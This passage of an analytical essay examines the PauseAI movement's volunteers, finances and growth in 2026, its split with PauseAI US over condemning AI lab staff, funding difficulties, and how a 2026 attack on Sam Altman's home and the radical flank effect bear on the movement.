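The people who took the greatest risks look much like McAdam's volunteers. Reichstadter had already fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to demand that the mayor of Miami-Dade County declare a climate emergency. Kaufmyn had campaigned for years. Trazzi began his strike in support of Reichstadter, and Sheremet fasted beside Trazzi. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, met Reichstadter at a protest about immigration and became worried about AI through him and his friends. About three months later, she was sitting with him outside Anthropic and considering her own hunger strike.

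The software developers fit McAdam's pattern less well. Petillo had no background in activism and had kept his distance from it as a teenager, partly because his mother was an environmental campaigner. Meindertsma founded his organisation, so he could hardly have followed friends into it. But both chose legal, low-risk work, and McAdam was trying to explain high-risk activism. The developer who quit in March 2026 fits the pattern better. He had been convinced for months, but left his job only after he had met other members face to face.

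Having few obligations also seems to have helped. Kaufmyn had retired, Petillo was ready to leave his profession, and Meindertsma ran his own firm, so he didn't have to ask an employer for leave. Reichstadter is an exception because he has children, and he gave their safety as a reason for his strike.

A handful of profiles cannot confirm any of this, because everyone described here took part. McAdam's study was informative because he could also examine 241 people who did not. Press coverage also favours unusual cases, as it does with famous whistleblowers. PauseAI could test this better by asking new members about their friends, past activism and family duties when they sign up, then checking a year later which of them had done any activism.

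### Income, careers and peace of mind

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 across more than 15 countries in its first three years. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. An engineer who could work at a frontier lab but campaigns against it instead may therefore give up more in a year than PauseAI spent in those three years.

Few of the volunteers had that choice. The developer who quit in March wrote that he was not rich and was unlikely to find highly paid work, especially now that AI was replacing programmers. He had considered earning money to donate but decided that giving his time would be worth more. He gave up less money than a lab researcher would have, but he probably has less to fall back on, and he may have to explain the gap in his work history to employers who are hiring fewer programmers.

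Payment for activism is scarce and irregular. PauseAI has given out more than €40,000 in small grants for volunteers' projects, equivalent to about €400 for each of the roughly 100 volunteers it counted at the time. PauseAI UK spends around £100,000 a year on staff and activities, less than some software companies pay one senior engineer.

Paid posts have not always lasted long. PauseAI's first full-time employee, Ella Hughes, left after a year, as the group announced in *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. Four of the eight people on the leadership team that PauseAI listed in late 2025 are missing from its more recent list. Elmore now appears among the heads of national groups, but Hughes, Petillo and Tom Bibby, who had directed communications, are no longer listed. Exhaustion may explain some of these changes, but the group also reorganised around a smaller professional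 team, so the lists alone don't show why anyone left.

A criminal record would harm a young engineer more than a retired teacher. Many employers check for convictions, and an arrest can complicate a visa application. The 13 students in Washington may therefore have risked more than Kaufmyn did, even if none of them goes to jail.

Younger activists may also give up a career before it begins. Laiba Rehman was studying astrophysics at the University of Leicester and hoped to become a professor. She now believes AI could cause human extinction within two years, and has put her degree on hold to write about AI safety and volunteer for PauseAI. "I do cry about it a few times a week," she says in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. If her forecast is wrong, she will have lost some time but can probably return to her studies.

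Her distress comes from the forecast and might not end if she stopped campaigning. Several volunteers describe activism as a relief. Petillo gave up work he could no longer concentrate on, and the developer who quit in March found the new work "super rewarding" and said PauseAI had given him hope. People who burned out and left have less reason to write about it on the movement's forums, so these accounts probably make full-time activism look easier than it is.

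### Growth after September 2026

PauseAI's protests were tiny for its first year and have grown quickly since.

| Date | Protest | People |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI's first protest, in Brussels | 7 |
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in London | 2 |
| By April 2024 | The largest PauseAI protest so far | About 20 |
| 28 February 2026 | London march with Pull the Plug and other groups | More than 300 |
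| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI march in London | About 1,000 |

The February figure comes from a PauseAI press release (2026), and the November figure from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Both are rough. Pull the Plug, which focuses on harms AI is already causing, brought some of the February marchers, so PauseAI's own support may have grown faster than the table suggests. On 5 December, hundreds more people marched through London with Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

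PauseAI UK has estimated that its protests double in size every seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would have become about 700 by late November, so the march was somewhat larger than expected. The group has also imagined a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to respond. Growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years, and most people in the movement expect the decisive period to come sooner. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* similarly calculated that the number of dedicated volunteers would take about six years to grow from between five and ten to 10,000.

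*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within about two weeks in September 2026. They had read about AI agents hacking companies and about researchers who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent. Joseph Miller, the group's director and one of the two people at its first protest, said that growth had been fairly steady for three years until Coxon's warning changed everything.

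Signing up takes a minute, and far fewer people went on to march. Even if all 1,000 marchers in November had joined in September, they would have been at most 5 percent of the new supporters. Many of the others no doubt live far from London or had already written to their MPs. But McAdam's work would lead one to expect this gap, because most of the newcomers had seen a frightening story and did not yet know anyone in the group.

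PauseAI was poorly prepared to introduce them to one another. Its leaders had warned in June that people were already arriving faster than the organisation could take them in. It has volunteers train other volunteers, which takes weeks for each city, but the surge lasted days. In Germany, for example, an experienced organiser travels to a new city, helps local people hand out leaflets and publicise a first event, then brings the new group into a monthly call.

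In the summer of 2026, Fournes used PauseAI's *Into the endgame* to urge lab employees to quit and blow the whistle, and promised them support if they did. After Coxon resigned, Fournes's *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* asked people who work in AI safety to spend the next few days only contacting journalists and politicians, joining protests and speaking out. A programmer could do most of this during a week's leave, without quitting their job.

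The surge came when PauseAI was short of money. In June it had expected to run out in October, but a large donation then added about two months. PauseAI UK was worse off, because the international group could pay its costs only until the end of June. An appeal had raised about £5,000 from individuals, enough for less than three weeks of its usual spending. To explain why his group reached fewer people than the Future of Life Institute, Fournes cited the $17 million the institute spent in 2024.

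He also said that if the money ran out, PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers, as it was when Meindertsma started it. The Australian branch, which does not depend on the central budget, expected to carry on either way.

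## Disputes over blame, funding and violence

In the summer of 2026, Maxime Fournes promised support to lab employees who quit, while Holly Elmore of PauseAI US warned lab employees that they might one day go to prison. Both wanted a pause in frontier AI development and wanted people to leave the labs, but they disagreed about whether campaigners should condemn the people who build frontier AI or try to win them over. PauseAI publicly broke with PauseAI US that summer.

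### Elmore's case for condemnation

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had worked for the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy, announced he was joining Anthropic. He published a long essay giving the reasons for and against the move. Elmore called him a "sellout" on X. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, the podcaster Liron Shapira asked her to defend this and similar attacks on named people. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said. She thought Carlsmith's candour made things worse, because he had explained why the job was wrong and then taken it.

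Elmore argues that more evidence of danger is unlikely to change what lab employees do, because many of them already accept that AI might kill everyone. She thinks they stay comfortable partly because friends and admired colleagues approve, and that Carlsmith's arrival reassured others at Anthropic that they had chosen well. If that approval stopped, they would lose something by taking the job. In a June post on what she calls "callouts", Elmore wrote that hesitating to correct people who build dangerous AI "would be to sell out the entire world for their comfort".

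A forum comment, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, argues that most people attach moral judgements to other people, not to abstract risks. It adds that if campaigners say an industry may exterminate humanity but treat its staff as respected colleagues, the public may conclude that the campaigners don't believe their own warning.

Elmore also thinks that friendly engagement has already failed. Evan Hubinger once argued to her that companies should make conditional commitments, which bind them to act if their models reach a certain level of danger. She told Shapira that Anthropic had since dropped its commitments twice and that Hubinger still worked there. Each revision of a safety policy makes a company's next promise less persuasive, even when the company has good reasons for the change.

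In her most contentious proposal, she compared AI developers to the defendants at Nuremberg, Nazi leaders whom the Allies tried after the Second World War, partly for acts that no statute had defined as crimes when they committed them. She argued that people would want justice if AI came close to causing a catastrophe and the world then stopped its development. She thought prison would be just for those who had knowingly put others at such risk. She ruled out vigilante justice and said she was not advocating executions. She mainly wanted lab staff to imagine "being considered one of the greatest villains ever" and leave while they could.

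Shapira supports a pause and is a member of PauseAI US, but he did not go as far as she did. He wanted lawmakers to ban the work first and punish people only for what they did after the ban.

His position avoids a weakness in Elmore's. Suppose a researcher has spent three years training frontier models. If she expects a future court to punish her for that work whatever she does next, quitting won't protect her, and she has a reason to help her company defeat the campaign for a pause. The threat of punishment encourages her to leave only if she believes that leaving will earn her leniency. Elmore accepted that prosecutors might spare people who helped with safety afterwards, but comparing a researcher to a Nazi is unlikely to convince her that she would be spared.

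There is also little evidence that callouts persuade insiders to resign. Jacob Coxon gave other reasons for leaving Anthropic, and his warning gained much of its force from the endorsement of Hubinger, whom Elmore has attacked by name. Elmore could reply that callouts mostly put pressure on people who then never join. That is possible, but nobody reports those decisions, so her strategy is very hard to test.

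### PauseAI's case for persuasion

PauseAI does not object to criticism of companies, but it has a rule against attacking the character of the people in them: "We do not make humans the problem. The problem is their actions." It considers such attacks incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence, and thinks that vilifying people will drive away those whose agreement it needs. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes a community whose members are expected to be open, welcoming and respectful.

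This approach follows from the group's view of why the race continues. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that some company leaders and politicians would prefer to stop but think rivals would carry on without them. Such people need an agreement they can join, and are more likely to join one if they can change their minds without humiliation. A lab employee with doubts may also find it easier to talk to a campaigner who hasn't called her evil.

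Da Rui and Fournes also draw on the activist Bill Moyer, who thought that successful movements need four kinds of participant:

- Citizens, who show that ordinary people share the concern.
- Reformers, who work on policy inside institutions.
- Rebels, who force the issue into public view through defiance.
- Change agents, who organise concerned citizens into a lasting majority.

PauseAI considers itself a change agent. It holds protests to show politicians how many voters care, and fears that newcomers will stay away if the public sees it as a group of rebels.

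The most serious objection is that a person's actions are evidence of their character. If an executive has broken several promises, voters and treaty negotiators need to know whether they can trust the executive to keep the next one. PauseAI's own writing shows how hard it is to criticise actions without judging character. Da Rui and Fournes describe some companies and governments as "just reckless" and "prepared to gamble everyone's lives", which is at least close to a judgement of character, although it names nobody.

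A workable compromise came up in the forum debate after the break. An organisation could publish a record that anyone can check, such as a list of commitments a company made and later dropped, and leave its members to say what they think of the people responsible. Thousands of supporters can agree that a promise was broken while disagreeing about whether the person who broke it was malicious, weak or mistaken. This would not satisfy Elmore, who believes the condemnation itself is what brings results.

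### The break between PauseAI and PauseAI US

The two organisations had separate leaders before the summer of 2026, but they shared a name and a central demand. PauseAI told supporters that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". It cited its rule against attacking people's character as the reason, and said it looked forward to working with volunteers in the United States and elsewhere.

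Elmore had already made her position on that rule public. In addition to her post on callouts, she had published another on 29 June, in which she argued that everyone she had called out had already made "a conscious deal with the devil". She had also told Shapira that hedging their bets lets people who claim to fear AI avoid fighting for the future they want. In her view, a rule against judging them would protect the people who most need to hear criticism.

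Supporters of the break said PauseAI US had been damaging PauseAI's reputation. One British volunteer had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed the whole organisation endorsed Elmore's hostility. Others said that Elmore had alienated potential allies, and that funders' dislike of her group made it harder for PauseAI to raise money.

Critics of PauseAI replied that it stretched the meaning of "nonviolence" too far by counting character attacks as a breach of it, since courts, voters and employers judge character every day. Some thought PauseAI had good reasons to separate but had given a bad one. They would have preferred it to say plainly that it found Elmore's conduct counterproductive. Critics also complained that the statement quoted almost nothing she had said, which made the charge hard for readers to judge. Volunteers who had come to help bring about a pause wondered which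 organisation to work for.

The practical case for separation is stronger than the principle PauseAI cited for it. Elmore's posts affected the reputation of PauseAI, which did not employ her and could not overrule her. But disendorsing her leaves most of the confusion in place as long as both organisations keep the same name, because a politician who receives a letter from "PauseAI" may never have heard of the dispute.

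### Why protest groups struggle for money

Goldman reports that PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter inspired the group's name. The institute's support shows that not all AI safety funders avoid protest groups, but a small organisation that relies heavily on one donor could lose much of its funding if that donor changes its mind.

Elmore says she learned early that other funders were reluctant. She had worked for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose main client was Open Philanthropy, and knew how to propose a new cause to that funder. She told Shapira that when she suggested work on a pause, Open Philanthropy gave reasons against it that made no sense to her, although it paid for brief studies of many stranger ideas. She noticed that its AI safety spending went largely to technical research, which often led people to jobs at the labs.

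Elmore suspects that personal ties explain this. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This is a real conflict of interest, but it doesn't show why the funder turned down a particular proposal, and Elmore's account gives only one side of those conversations.

Funders may doubt that protest works. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that many people in AI safety expect little from winning over the public, or think nobody could build a large enough movement in time. In response, they cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with their position at their Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

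Readers objected that the US government had imposed a ban involving Anthropic's Fable model without any mass movement demanding it. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, but argued more narrowly that a lasting international pause needs a movement behind it, because one leader can undo another's overnight decision just as quickly.

Reputation is another reason for caution. Fournes said Yoshua Bengio and others like him deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect their position in the middle ground. A funder with friends in government and at the labs may do the same even if it agrees with everything PauseAI has said, particularly if it fears bad publicity about PauseAI US.

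One participant in the forum debate claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety work, had refused to fund PauseAI under a ban on all advocacy and on anything resembling a call for violence. This account of the fund's policy is second-hand and has not been established.

Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given the urgency. Vael Gates founded such a group and assembled the article largely from the organisations' descriptions of themselves, so it is partly an appeal. But Gates also points out that a group that expects to run out of money tends to save what it has, and may therefore hold back during the few weeks when action would achieve most. PauseAI was in this position during the surge of sign-ups in September 2026.

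Gates also reports a funding shortage in both of the main legal forms for American campaign groups. Donations to 501(c)(3) organisations are tax-deductible, but the law limits how much these groups can lobby. Those registered as 501(c)(4)s can lobby freely, but their donors get no deduction. If tax rules were the main obstacle, protest and public education should be easier to fund than lobbying, since 501(c)(3) organisations may do both with tax-deductible donations.

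Wealthy supporters of AI safety seem less wary of politics than of street protest. By October 2026, political action committees (PACs) that favour AI safety had become a major source of election funding, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Their main opponent, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million from donors who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That sum is over 160 times what PauseAI spent in three years. Donors who want to influence Congress before an election can buy advertisements in a particular district within days, whereas a local protest group may take years to build and may embarrass them.

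### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

Violence, or the fear of it, increases that wariness. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she had "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. Stop AI committed itself to nonviolence.

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, then 27, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted a Stop AI leader during an internal dispute, in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, and then disappeared. He was still missing when Goldman wrote about the case in April 2026.

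The lockdown is established, but the threat and the assault are allegations, and Kirchner has not publicly given his side. Stop AI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone tried to set fire to Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who is also accused of trying to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn the building.

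Reporters soon found that the suspect had used PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI said he had joined two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore told Shapira that the suspect had received a warning on the server for a message about the end being near. He never completed the steps to become a volunteer, and PauseAI says he was not a member.

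He had also joined Stop AI's public forum, where, according to the group, he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped taking part several months before the attack. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned the attack, and PauseAI called the violence "morally wrong" and contrary to its aims.

The criminal accusations were still unproven in the summer. On 8 July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported. New details about the man's mental health also emerged that day.

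#### Whether warnings cause violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety campaigners, argued that the campaigners shared the blame. She told Goldman that young, anxious people looking for a purpose "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric", even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of protest groups. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment and push a few of them towards extremes.

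The suspect's messages cannot settle this. He was one of thousands of people in PauseAI's wider community, and someone already drawn to violence might look for groups that share his fears. He could also have met the same warnings in newspapers or in statements by the heads of AI companies. The groups' rules may have restrained him for a while, or he may only have learned to stay quiet. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". It is plausible that organising steers people away from violence, but nobody has tested this.

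After Weiss-Blatt connected PauseAI's rhetoric to the attack, Elmore received comments she found frightening. She accused Weiss-Blatt of endangering her, arguing that falsely blaming her for violence could inspire someone to hurt her. Her fear was reasonable, but her argument also applies to her own callouts. Telling the public that a named philosopher at Anthropic is a bad person who is helping to endanger everyone on Earth could also put that person at risk, even without a call for violence. Moral criticism is still legitimate, but this risk is a reason to be accurate about individuals and to state a lawful remedy alongside the charge.

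The attack immediately made work harder for peaceful campaigners. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and had to answer questions about a man who she said had had little to do with her group. Some Stop AI members worried about being associated with him. The movement still grew, and PauseAI's London march in November 2026 was about three times the size of the one in February. But the march might have been larger without the attack, and the attack may put donors off for longer than it does marchers.

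### The radical flank effect

Some of Elmore's defenders argue that her harshness helps more moderate campaigners by making them look reasonable. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a militant wing changes public support for the moderates in the same movement. A frightened public may turn to the moderates as people it can deal with, or it may reject everyone associated with the cause.

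Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. In each, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the description of another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

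The finding supports Elmore's defenders less than they might expect. PauseAI US holds legal demonstrations and lobbies Congress, much as PauseAI does. The two groups differ mainly in how they talk about people, and the experiments did not test the effect of insults. Stop AI's blockades are closer to radical tactics, but they are peaceful, unlike the violence some participants read about.

The experiments also made the two groups easy to tell apart. In April 2026, news reports connected the suspect to PauseAI through a chat server, and many readers would not have known how PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI differed. As a hypothetical example, a violent act might raise support for the moderates by 4 percentage points among people who can distinguish the groups and lower it by 20 points among those who cannot. The moderates would then lose support overall if more than one person in six confused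 the groups. The true numbers are unknown, but the similar names of these three small organisations make a benefit less likely.

Participants also gave their opinions soon after reading a short description. The experiments did not measure whether, after an attack, legislators would still meet campaigners, foundations would renew grants, or frightened lab employees would keep talking to protesters. Support for a moderate group could rise while the movement as a whole lost influence, and even a reliable increase in support would not justify attacking anyone.

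PauseAI's leaders partly accept the theory behind the effect. Da Rui and Fournes write that radical activists are useful alongside experts and lobbyists because they widen the range of views people consider acceptable. Both leaders refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence. A more confrontational group can make PauseAI look moderate only if people know that the two groups are separate, which is a better argument for the break with PauseAI US than the one PauseAI gave.
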